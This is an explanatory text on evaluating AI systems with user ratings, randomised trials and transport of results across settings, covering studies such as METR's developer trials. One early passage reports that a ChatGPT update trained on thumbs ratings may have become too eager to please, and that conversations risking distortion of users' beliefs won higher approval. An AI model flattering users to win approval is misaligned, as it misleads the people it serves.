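Thumbs ratings come from a product's own users, but very few users leave them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a programming assistant, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (2026) found only 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions, but 10,337 cases where users repeated a request and 4,773 where they rephrased one. A repeated request doesn't always mean the user is unhappy, but these cases outnumber dislikes by so much that most dissatisfied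 users probably never click dislike.

Low response makes large errors possible without showing their direction. In October 2024, about 76% of the ratings that users gave Anthropic's Claude were positive, and in November about 73%, according to Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026). The paper warns that people who rate are a self-selected group and that these figures are not comparable with rates in general traffic. If dissatisfied users are $\kappa$ times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, then

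$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \kappa \times \frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}}$$

where $q$ is the true share of satisfactory replies. If 75% of ratings are positive, the true share could be any of the following.

| Who is more likely to rate | $\kappa$ | True share satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users, by 2.5 times | 0.4 | 55% |
| Neither | 1 | 75% |
| Dissatisfied users, by 2.5 times | 2.5 | 88% |

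Even if every user rated replies, the ratings would measure approval, not whether a reply was good for the person. *Who's in Charge?* reports higher approval for conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs or decisions. This matters more when companies train models on ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes may together have made the model too eager to please.

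#### An attempt to correct sparse feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to recover the true share from ratings alone. They sort interactions into topics and use a statistical model to estimate quality in each. Let $r_+$ be the chance that a satisfied user rates a reply and $r_-$ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. In each topic, the ratings supply two numbers:

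$$\text{thumbs-up rate} = q\,r_+, \qquad \text{thumbs-down rate} = (1-q)\,r_-$$

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. The same data could come from many good replies that users rarely rate or from fewer good replies that they rate more often. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore assume that $r_+$ is around 7% and that dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

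They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI answers with scores from GPT-4. They hid the scores and simulated ratings in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, depending on the topic.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| True value, by GPT-4's scores | 62.5% |
| Raw share of positive ratings | 26% |
| Reweighted by topic | 38% |
| One pair of response rates for all topics | 85% |
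| Assumptions about response rates | 55% (interval 38% to 72%) |

Reweighting by topic removes only the bias that comes from some topics getting more ratings than others. Using assumptions about response rates brought the estimate much closer to the true value, and the intervals contained that value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation.

But the assumptions fit the simulation unusually well. The simulator drew $r_+$ from between 2% and 12%, which averages to the assumed 7%. About 4.4% of interactions got a thumbs-up, and dividing this by 7% gives 62%, almost the right answer. When the simulated ratings did not depend on satisfaction, the method was off by 12.5 points, while plain reweighting by topic was off by 0.2.

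For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half of all replies are good and setting the other assumptions from the observed ratings. The assumed $r_+$ is then twice the thumbs-up rate. Dividing the thumbs-up rate by twice itself always gives 50%, so the central estimate for the whole product largely repeats the starting guess. They argue that setting the assumptions this way is not circular, because the assumptions are loose and any plausible quality level leads to similar settings.

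The method also drops about 49% of the interactions because they fit no topic, which causes a coverage error if the AI system answers those better or worse than the rest. Its intervals are typically 40 points wide, roughly what an evaluator would get by grading 23 random interactions. Grading 400 random interactions would give an interval about 10 points wide without any assumption about who clicks, although a grader's verdict may differ from the user's. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the estimate against a small set of graded interactions.

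### Choosing models when group shares are unknown

If an evaluator has votes from each group but does not know the groups' shares, another option is to look for a choice of models that does reasonably well under any mix. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, propose such a method. A *lottery* here is a rule that picks a model at random with set probabilities, such as model 1 for two requests in three. Let $M_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that model $i$ wins against model $j$ minus the share it loses. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities $p$ such that

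$$p^{\top}M\,q \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q$$

There is a lottery over models that no other model or mixture of models can beat in more than half of comparisons, on average. It exists even when preferences form a cycle that a ranking can't represent, with voters preferring model 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

But maximal lotteries do not solve the problem of unknown shares, because they start from pooled votes. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models. Among English speakers, model 1 wins 80% of comparisons with each of the others, and model 2 wins 80% against model 3. Spanish speakers' preferences form the circle just described, also with 80% wins. If English speakers are 51% of voters, the maximal lottery always picks model 1. If they are 49%, it picks models 1 and 3 each about half the time.

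Their alternative, the *robust lottery*, maximises the worst result over all groups and all opponents:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \min_{g}\; \min_{q}\; p^{\top}M^{(g)}q$$

where $M^{(g)}$ contains the votes of group $g$ alone. In the example, it picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. It then wins at least 40% of comparisons against any opponent in either language, and so under any mix of the two. Model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

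On LMArena votes split into four language groups, the maximal lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its picks among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, and had a higher win rate in its worst language.

The robust lottery removes the need for population shares, but only for groups that the data identify. It can protect Spanish speakers because the data record the language of each prompt, but it can't protect older users because the data don't show which votes are theirs. It also doesn't correct for self-selection within a group, which still biases the result. And because the worst-off group determines the choice, a few noisy votes from a small group could change which models everyone gets.

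## Measuring effects that differ between users

Most of the estimates so far describe how well an AI system performs or how people rate it, and HUMAINE found that ratings vary with age. These estimates don't measure whether AI improves people's results, or which people it helps. The same tool can help one person and hinder another because the two would have had different results without it.

Suppose a company has equal numbers of novices and experts, and measures how many tasks they complete correctly.

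| Group | Without AI | With AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| Experts | 90% | 78% | −12 points |
| Everyone | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The AI helps novices and harms experts. Someone who saw only the column for people using the AI might conclude that it suits experts best, because experts in that column do better than novices by 16 points. Averaged over all users, the AI appears to make no difference, but giving it only to novices would raise the company's overall rate from 70% to 76%.

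An effect that differs in size or sign between users or settings is a *heterogeneous treatment effect*. The same idea applies when one AI system replaces another, but the effect is then measured relative to the old system instead of no AI.

### Potential outcomes

Let $Y_i(1)$ be person $i$'s result with the AI and $Y_i(0)$ the result the same person would have had without it. Statisticians call these two values *potential outcomes*. The effect on person $i$ is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. The *average effect* $\tau$ and the *conditional average effect* $\tau(x)$, for people with characteristics $x$, are

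$$\tau = E[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)], \qquad \tau(x) = E[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \mid X_i = x]$$

In the table, $\tau$ is zero, $\tau(\text{novice})$ is +12 points and $\tau(\text{expert})$ is −12 points.

An evaluator comparing two models' answers can send the same request to both and see both outcomes. But a person who has done a task with AI can't do it again as if for the first time, so researchers see each person's outcome with AI or without it, never both. They can still estimate average effects by assigning people at random, as in Bean and colleagues' medical study. If chance decides who gets the AI, the people without it show what would have happened, on average, to those with it. The same is true within any group defined before the assignment, so the difference in average outcomes between novices with and without the AI estimates $\tau(\text{novice})$.

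A conditional effect is still an average over the users in a group. If novices' success rate rises from 50% to 62% with the AI, it may have helped 12% of them and harmed nobody, or helped 50% and harmed 38%. A randomised trial can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions, because researchers see each novice's outcome either with the AI or without it, never both.

### Stratified randomisation and interaction tests

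In *stratified randomisation*, researchers divide the participants into strata, such as novices and experts, and randomly choose who in each stratum gets the AI. This differs from stratified sampling, in which researchers use strata to choose who enters the study.

Stratified randomisation matters most for small groups. If a trial has ten novices and assigns each by a coin flip, there is an 11% chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to two. With an eight-to-two split, the standard error of the effect on novices is 25% larger than with the five-to-five split that stratified randomisation guarantees.

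To find out whether the effect differs between groups, researchers can fit a regression with an *interaction* term. With $A_i = 1$ for people given the AI and $X_i = 1$ for experts,

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta_1 A_i + \beta_2 X_i + \beta_3 A_i X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The effect on novices is $\beta_1$, the effect on experts is $\beta_1 + \beta_3$, and $\beta_3$ is the difference between them. In the table, $\beta_1$ is +12 and $\beta_3$ is −24. The interaction test checks whether $\beta_3$ could plausibly be zero.

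Testing each group separately and reporting that the AI "works for novices but not for experts" is a common shortcut that can mislead. Suppose the estimated effects are 10 points for novices and 5 for experts, each with a standard error of 4. Only the effect for novices is statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects is 5 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is weak evidence that the effect differs between the groups.

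### Why interactions need larger samples

Suppose $n$ people take part, half of them get the AI, and outcomes have standard deviation $\sigma$. The average effect is a difference between two means of $n/2$ people each, so its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}$$

If novices and experts are equally numerous, each group's effect is estimated from half as many people and has variance $8\sigma^2/n$. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, so its variance is the sum of theirs, $16\sigma^2/n$. Its standard error is $4\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, twice that of the average effect.

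An interaction as large as the average effect therefore needs four times as many people for the same chance of detection. An interaction half that size needs sixteen times as many, because the standard error must be halved again. For a group that makes up a share $g$ of participants, the variance of the interaction estimate is $1/[g(1-g)]$ times that of the average effect, so smaller groups require even larger trials. The table assumes that a trial needs 400 people to detect the average effect.

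| Interaction, relative to the average effect | People needed, two equal groups | People needed, one group is 10% of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 1,600 | about 4,400 |
| Half the size | 6,400 | about 17,800 |

Despite these multiples, some interactions are not hard to find. In the company example, the interaction is 24 points, and a trial of about 400 people doing one task each would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The average effect in that example is exactly zero, so estimating it would not reveal the interaction at any sample size.

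### Searching for subgroups

Researchers who find no average effect may be tempted to test one subgroup after another. If the AI has no effect on anyone, 20 independent subgroup tests at the usual 5% level will produce at least one "significant" result 64% of the time.

The simplest protection against false alarms is to name the subgroups before seeing the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends doing this for baseline skill, familiarity with AI, demographics and type of task. It also recommends calculating the sample size needed to detect interactions and labelling any later findings as exploratory. For new causal claims, it sets the significance threshold at 0.005 instead of 0.05. With 20 independent tests, that would cut the chance of at least one false alarm from 64% to about 10%, but a trial would need about 70% more people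 to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect.

Partial pooling, which pulls small groups' estimates towards the average, also works for effects. It shrinks estimates that are large only by chance, so researchers gain less by searching for groups with large effects. But it also makes a small group that the AI really does harm look closer to average than it is.

#### Causal forests

A *causal forest* searches for differences automatically. Researchers give it each person's outcome, whether the person got the AI, and a list of characteristics recorded before the assignment. The method then works as follows:

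1. It draws a random part of the data and divides that part into two halves.
2. With the first half it grows a tree, which repeatedly splits people by a characteristic, such as more or less than a year's experience. It chooses the splits that make the estimated effects on the two sides differ most.
3. It sends the second half down the finished tree and uses only these people to estimate the effect in each final group.
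4. It repeats this for many trees and combines them, giving more weight to people who often end up in the same group as the person of interest.

The output is an estimated effect for any combination of characteristics, usually with a confidence interval.

*Honest splitting* uses one set of users to choose the groups and another to estimate the effects. Without it, the largest estimated effects tend to be too large, for the same reason that the highest observed failure rate among several groups tends to be too high.

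A causal forest still needs enough data to estimate interactions, and honest splitting leaves fewer people for each estimate. A useful check is to take people who were not used to build the forest, rank them by predicted effect, and compare the actual effects in the top and bottom halves. If the two are similar, the differences the forest found are probably noise.

### Customer-support agents

The best-known evidence that AI helps novices more than experts comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who studied 5,179 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the assistant increased the issues agents resolved per hour by about 14%. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the assistant helped newer and less skilled agents most and did little for the most skilled or experienced.

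The employer gave the assistant to different agents at different times, without assigning it at random, and the researchers used those still waiting as the comparison. This works if both sets of agents would otherwise have improved at the same rate. The condition is especially important for comparisons by experience, because new agents improve quickly anyway. The researchers therefore have to compare their progress with that of equally new agents who don't yet have the assistant.

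A later trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba did use random assignment. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year. Of these, 2,895 worked for four weeks in early 2024 with an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The others worked as before.

On average, access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 8.2% and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It had no detectable effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues also divided the agents into fifths by their average rating in the previous four weeks.

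| Agents, by earlier rating | Chats in which they used the assistant | Estimated effect of access on ratings | Change in rating of agents with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.81 | +0.80 |
| Second | 25% | +0.19 | +0.26 |
| Middle | 22% | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Fourth | 18% | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.28 | −0.16 |

The assistant's apparent large benefit to the weakest agents and harm to the best may be due to *regression to the mean*. The estimated effects are suspiciously close to the last column, a plain before-and-after comparison. Agents had about 37 ratings each before the trial, so chance alone could easily move an agent's average by 0.3 points, and by more for those with few ratings. The lowest fifth therefore includes many agents who had been unlucky, and their ratings would have risen without any AI. The highest fifth's ratings would have fallen for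 the same reason.

A comparison between the lowest fifth of agents with access and the lowest fifth without it would remove the effect of regression to the mean. Ni and colleagues' regression has a term for each agent and each day, but apparently none for how each fifth would have changed without access. If so, it compares the lowest fifth with the whole control group, and part of the +0.81 and the −0.28 is regression to the mean.

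Some evidence suggests that the pattern is at least partly real. Ni and colleagues report that it also holds when they group agents by other measures, such as speed. Among the best agents, using the assistant was also associated with slower replies late in the chat and more customers returning within ten minutes. They suspect that the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. This problem does not affect the overall effect of +0.04, which doesn't depend on the grouping.

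The effect of access to a tool can also differ between groups only because some groups use it more. Access cut the time to identify a problem by 6.6% for the weakest fifth of agents and 4.0% for the strongest fifth. The estimated effect of using the assistant in every chat was about the same, at 17% and 18%. On this outcome, the weakest agents seem to have gained more from access only because they used the assistant about twice as often.

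### METR's trials of software developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied people at the other end of the experience range. The 16 developers in this METR trial had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks they planned to do and estimated how long each would take. They then learned from a coin flip for each task whether they could use AI on it. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, mostly using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

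Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

The raw difference was 34%, because the AI group happened to get slightly longer tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the developers' forecasts. The correction is sound because developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced them. The researchers had first tried randomising in blocks, which would have limited such imbalances, but they stopped after 25 tasks because the developers' task lists were too short.

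The trial was large enough to detect the average slowdown but not to show who was slowed down most. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, the interval implies a standard error of about 0.08. The standard error for the difference in effect between two equal halves of the tasks would be twice that, about 0.16. The trial would therefore have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as no effect in one half and a 56% slowdown in the other, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

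Estimates for single developers are even weaker. Three quarters of the 16 developers were slower with AI, but that is close to what we would expect if AI affected them all equally. If each had a true slowdown of 19% and did the same number of tasks, about 71% would appear slower, and the rest would appear faster only by chance.

Subgroup findings can be fragile. In the trial, developers with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, the main AI coding tool, appeared to save about 25% of their time by using AI, but this group contained only one developer. After publication, another developer reported that they had misstated their experience and belonged in the group too, and the estimated saving fell to roughly zero. Partial pooling would have given a more cautious estimate from the start. If developers' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, a typical developer's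 apparent 25% saving would become an estimated slowdown of about 9%. Becker and colleagues describe their subgroup analyses as speculative.

#### Developers who would not work without AI

AI coding tools improved quickly after the trial, so METR began another in August 2025. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed task completion time by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). The gap between these estimates is about one standard error, which is too small to show that the groups differ.

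METR considers these results an unreliable guide to the current effect, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from joining. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR gives no figure for the tasks lost, but it thinks the losses affect only a minority of both developers and tasks.

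If a developer holds back some tasks before the coin flip, the trial's comparison is still valid, but only for the tasks that remain. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 30%. If the developer holds back 60% of the tasks where AI helps most, a perfectly run trial of the rest will find a saving of about 21%.

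Abandoning a task after the coin flip is worse, because it makes the two groups of tasks no longer alike. In the first trial, developers rarely did this, and about equally in both groups, leaving seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it. In the second, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly dropped long tasks, working without AI would look faster than it is.

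METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved and that AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The people most likely to be missing from the sample are those who rely on AI most, and AI may also help them most. Weighting the sample by age or years of experience wouldn't correct for their absence.

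METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and assigning developers rather than individual tasks to each condition. Assigning developers would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. It would also make estimates less precise, because each developer's tasks would be assigned together as a cluster.

METR is also trying to measure time savings without a control group. In its study of Claude Code conversations, Claude estimates how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compares the estimate with the time the task took. Anthropic reports early signs that newer models save more time. It also reports that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study, but estimates can correlate with the true times and still be consistently too high or too low. If Claude estimated twice the true time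 for every task, the correlation would be perfect, yet a tool that saved no time would appear to cut task time in half.

### Why long-standing Claude users succeed more often

In March 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude from one week in February. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded in 73.1% of their conversations, compared with 66.7% for newer users. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The 6.4-point gap shrank to about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same tasks, and was about 4 points after they also adjusted for the model, type of use, country and language.

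"Experience" here means time using Claude, not time in a job, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding that AI helps inexperienced workers most. The result describes how outcomes vary between users, but it can't show whom Claude helps more because the data include no outcomes without AI.

The researchers think the gap is consistent with people learning to use Claude better, but it could arise even if nobody learned anything. Suppose half of new users are good at getting useful answers and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 60% of the time. Together they succeed 70% of the time. If 70% of the first half are still using Claude six months later but only 30% of the second half, those who remain will succeed 74% of the time. This 4-point gap is as large as Anthropic's adjusted estimate, and it comes entirely from who stayed.

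Early adopters may also have been more technically skilled from the start. The researchers acknowledge both explanations. Adjusting for task, country and language can't rule them out, because people who match on all three can still differ in skill, patience or how well Claude suits them. A randomised trial balances such differences on average, even if nobody records them.

Some adjustments may remove part of the effect. If experience teaches people to choose a stronger model for hard problems, comparing only conversations with the same model leaves out that part of what they learned. The adjusted gap could therefore be too small as well as too large.

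Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Copilot gives some evidence that users differ from the start, since the differences between light and heavy users were much larger than the changes in individuals over time. Following the same Claude users from their first week would show whether they improve, though their improvement would have to be separated from the model's. A company could test whether training helps by offering it to a random half of its new users and comparing the two groups' success six months later, including people who had stopped using Claude.

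## Applying results to settings that were not sampled

The average effect of AI depends on who uses it and for what, so a hospital can't assume that a successful trial elsewhere would have the same result with its own staff. *Transportability* refers to the conditions under which researchers can use an effect measured in one population to compute the effect in another. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) uses the term only when the study's participants come from outside the new population. If a company tests an assistant in 12 of its 100 offices and applies the result to all 100, the paper's term is *generalizability*. The calculation is much the same in both cases.

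### The transport formula

Suppose hospital A runs a randomised trial of an AI assistant that drafts doctors' notes. The assistant saves 6 minutes on a routine note but adds 2 minutes to a complex one, because the doctor has to correct the draft. Hospital B has not run a trial but knows that most of its notes are complex.

| Type of note | Minutes saved | Share at hospital A | Share at hospital B |
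|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 6 | 80% | 30% |
| Complex | −2 | 20% | 70% |
| **Average minutes saved** | | **4.4** | **0.4** |

The average saving almost disappears at hospital B, although the assistant has the same effect on each type of note in both places. The calculation is

$$\tau^{*} = \sum_x \tau(x)\,P^{*}(x)$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the effect on notes of type $x$ in the trial and $P^{*}(x)$ is that type's share in the new hospital. This is post-stratification with effects in place of ratings. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. The researchers estimate the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's age shares.

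The new estimate can be much less precise than the original. Suppose the trial covered 1,000 notes, doctors wrote half of each type with the assistant, and writing times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the notes are independent, the standard error is 0.63 minutes for hospital A and 1.01 for hospital B, because only 200 of the notes were complex. The interval for hospital B runs from about −1.6 to 2.4 minutes, so the trial can't show whether the assistant would save time there.

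The formula works only if the researchers measured every trait that changes the effect and differs between the two places, and the study included every type of setting in the new population. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (Lu and Basu, 2024) also requires the treatment to be the same in both populations, which may not be true if hospital B gets a newer version of the model.

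Results from a trial of an AI note-writing assistant at hospital A can apply to hospital B even if hospital B's doctors write more slowly, as long as the assistant has the same effect on each type of note at both hospitals. But whether the effect is the same can depend on whether it is measured in minutes or as a percentage. If a routine note takes 20 minutes at hospital A and 40 at hospital B, and the assistant saves 6 minutes at hospital A, it might also save 6 minutes at hospital B, or it might save the same 30%, which would be 12 minutes. Researchers can't tell which is right from a trial at hospital A alone.

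### Traits that stand in for other traits

Reweighting by the wrong trait can make an estimate worse. Suppose an AI assistant saves 10 minutes per note for doctors who already use AI often and no time for other doctors. Hospitals A and B record which doctors have taken an AI course, but not how often they use AI. At hospital A, the course is voluntary and 40% of doctors took it. Of those, 90% use AI often, compared with 10% of the rest. A trial at hospital A would therefore find a saving of 9 minutes per note for doctors who took the course and 1 minute for the others, or 4.2 minutes on average.

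Hospital B has the same share of frequent AI users, 42%, but requires every doctor to take the course. The transport formula predicts a saving of 9 minutes there, although the true saving is still 4.2 minutes, the same as the unadjusted result.

Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar case in which language skills stand in for age. One can't tell from the data on language skills whether the two cities differ in age or only in how early people acquire those skills, yet the two explanations require different formulas. Likewise, in the hospital example, someone has to know why course attendance differs. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore call transportability a causal notion rather than a statistical one. Job titles and self-rated AI skill probably have the same weakness in studies of AI use, since they can mean different things in different companies.

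The traits should also predate the AI's introduction. How heavily people use an assistant depends partly on the assistant, so a hospital that hasn't introduced it yet doesn't know its future shares of heavy and light users.

### A workflow that did not exist during the study

Suppose hospital B waits a year before adopting the assistant. By then, the product can also listen to a consultation and file the note without a doctor's review. The hospital expects to handle 25% of its notes this way, while routine drafts will make up 25% and complex drafts 50%. The average saving will be

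$$0.25 \times 6 + 0.50 \times (-2) + 0.25\,\tau_{new} = 0.5 + 0.25\,\tau_{new}$$

The trial contains no information about $\tau_{new}$, because nobody at hospital A worked this way. If the new workflow could save 10 minutes per note or add 10 minutes in later corrections, the average saving could be anywhere from −2 to +3 minutes. Unlike a failure rate, a time saving has no fixed limits, so the 10-minute figure has to come from judgement.

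This gap is easy to overlook. If an analyst counts the new notes as routine, the formula gives a saving of 2 minutes, with no sign that anything is wrong. A larger trial at hospital A wouldn't help. The problem is the same as a zero inclusion probability in a survey.

Lu and Basu suggest dividing the new population into three groups. The unrepresented group has no comparable people in the study, the underrepresented group has very few, and the well-represented group has enough for a reliable estimate. They estimate the effect for the well-represented group and test how the overall estimate changes under different assumptions about the other two. Reporting only the well-represented group is simpler, but it changes the estimand. In the example, the saving on the 75% of notes that resemble those in the trial is 0.67 minutes, which doesn't answer the hospital's question.

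A small local trial would help much more. If hospital B tested the new workflow on 200 notes, half of them with the AI, the standard error of $\tau_{new}$ would be about 1.4 minutes. Since the new workflow covers a quarter of the notes, this would add only about 0.35 minutes of standard error to the average.

Results also go out of date even when no new workflow appears. If only the mix of tasks changes, the evaluator can update each task's share and reuse the old effect estimates. If the model or its users change, those estimates may no longer hold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites interviews with 16 people who had run such trials. They reported trouble with fast-changing models and "shifting user baselines". The paper recommends that each study state the population, task, organisation and AI version to which its findings apply.

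### Early sites in an energy-saving programme

Researchers can rarely check an estimate applied to a new population against the actual result there. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, did so for Opower, a company that mailed households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, the programme had run as 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used data on 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the average saving in the other 101. One prediction came from assuming that savings changed linearly with household traits, and the other from reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones.

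| | Electricity saved |
|---|---|
| First ten trials | 1.71% |
| Linear prediction for the later 101 | 1.92% |
| Reweighted prediction for the later 101 | 1.67% |
| Actual average in the later 101 | 1.26% |

The linear adjustment made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others, and they made up 36% of households at the later sites but 12% at the early ones. Adjusting for this raised the predicted savings by about 0.24 points, but other differences made the later sites less responsive. Across the 101 sites, predicted and actual savings were not correlated.

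The early sites did better for several reasons. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas tended to join first, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. For-profit companies mostly joined later, and their customers responded less. Many companies also started with their heaviest users, who had more electricity to save. Allcott calls this *site selection bias*, meaning that a site's chance of adopting or evaluating a programme is related to how well the programme works there.

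Measured differences between companies explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Of the 101 later sites, 61 fell outside the range of the first ten sites on the measured traits.

Adding sites does not remove the bias if the same factors determine which ones join. Drawing sites at random would have helped a lot. The savings had a standard deviation of 0.45 points between sites, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically have differed from the average of all 111 by about 0.14 points.

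One way to check whether results apply to an unsampled site is to leave out one sampled site and predict its result from the others. Allcott tried this with the first ten sites and found that more flexible models reduced the error by only about 5%. Even perfect predictions would have been falsely reassuring about later sites, because all ten were early adopters.

Randomised trials are still useful despite this result. In the Opower data, trials at other sites predicted a site's savings better than a non-randomised comparison at the site itself.

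### Why AI trials face the same risk

A hospital that volunteers for an AI trial is likely to have managers who expect it to work, technical staff who can install it, and employees willing to learn it. All three could also make the AI more useful.

In a precedent from medicine, two large trials in the 1990s found that surgery on a hardened neck artery was relatively effective, but the trials had admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation then nearly doubled, and death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Allcott also compared US hospitals that had hosted clinical trials with those that had not. The host hospitals were larger, offered more advanced technology, and had lower death rates among patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia.

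The bias can also understate AI's benefits. An organisation that likes new tools may already have good software, which leaves less for AI to improve. Among individuals, METR's second trial probably understated the time saved because developers who relied most on AI did not take part.

The size of this bias in AI trials is hard to judge. Opower's letters were nearly the same everywhere, so Allcott could attribute most of the differences in results to the sites. AI products change so quickly that 100 trials of one version are unlikely.

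### Selecting sites by stratum

Most sites in a target population will never take part in a trial, so their effect dominates the average. If $n$ of $N$ equally sized sites take part,

$$\tau = \frac{n}{N}\,\tau_{in} + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\tau_{out}$$

Suppose 20 of 400 hospitals join a trial and save 4.4 minutes per note, while the other 380 would save 1 minute. The average over all 400 is then about 1.2 minutes.

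Random selection of sites is the textbook solution, but sites can refuse. Tipton (2014), in *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis*, cites a review in which only 7 of 273 social experiments had chosen their sites at random. Tipton's alternative requires a plan before recruitment begins:

1. List every site in the target population, with the traits that might change the effect.
2. Use cluster analysis, which groups similar sites automatically, to divide the list into strata.
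3. Give each stratum a quota in proportion to its share of the population.
4. Rank the sites in each stratum by how close they are to its average, and approach them in that order until the quota is full.
5. Record which sites refused, and compare the final sample with the population on every trait.

For site $i$ in stratum $j$, the distance used for the ranking is

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_h w_h\left(X_{ijh} - \bar{X}_{jh}\right)^2}$$

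where $X_{ijh}$ is the site's value on trait $h$ and $\bar{X}_{jh}$ is the stratum's average. Setting $w_h$ to one over the trait's variance gives all traits equal influence. Ranking is useful because a random draw of three or four sites per stratum can easily be unbalanced.

Tipton tested the method on an earlier trial of a mathematics programme, which had recruited 73 Texas schools with some attention to variety but no formal plan. Tipton divided 1,713 Texas schools into nine strata using 26 traits. The trial had far too many schools from one stratum and none from another, which contained small schools with many low-achieving students, and weighting could not have made up for the missing stratum. The sample planned with the method matched the population better than the trial's sample on most traits, even when Tipton assumed that the first 50 schools in every stratum would refuse.

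The assumption that schools refuse because of their rank may be too optimistic, since real sites may refuse because they expect little benefit. A hypothetical trial of an AI assistant in 20 of 400 hospitals shows why a report should include refusals.

| Stratum | Hospitals | Quota | Approached | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large teaching hospitals | 60 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mid-sized urban hospitals | 140 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
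| Small rural hospitals | 160 | 8 | 41 | 8 |
| Specialist hospitals | 40 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Four out of five rural hospitals refused to join the trial, and the eight that agreed may be unusually keen on AI, so the sample may be unrepresentative even though the trial filled every quota. The researchers could ask the hospitals that refused why, or put extra effort into persuading a few of them to join.

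The method also needs a complete list of sites and their traits. Many countries have such lists for hospitals, schools and businesses, but the lists are unlikely to record how staff use AI, which may affect the results more than size or location. A short survey of the sites before forming the strata could collect this information.

### FRAME's proposed panels

Evaluators could recreate workplace tasks and recruit people to do them, instead of recruiting workplaces. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes doing this through FRAME, a forum for AI measurement based at Virginia State University. Thousands of remote panel members would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report whether they used, reworked or abandoned the answers. Automated scripts would run the same scenarios, and both sets of results would be scored against the same criteria. The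 comparison could show where scripted tests misjudge how a system works with real users, as they did in Bean and colleagues' medical study.

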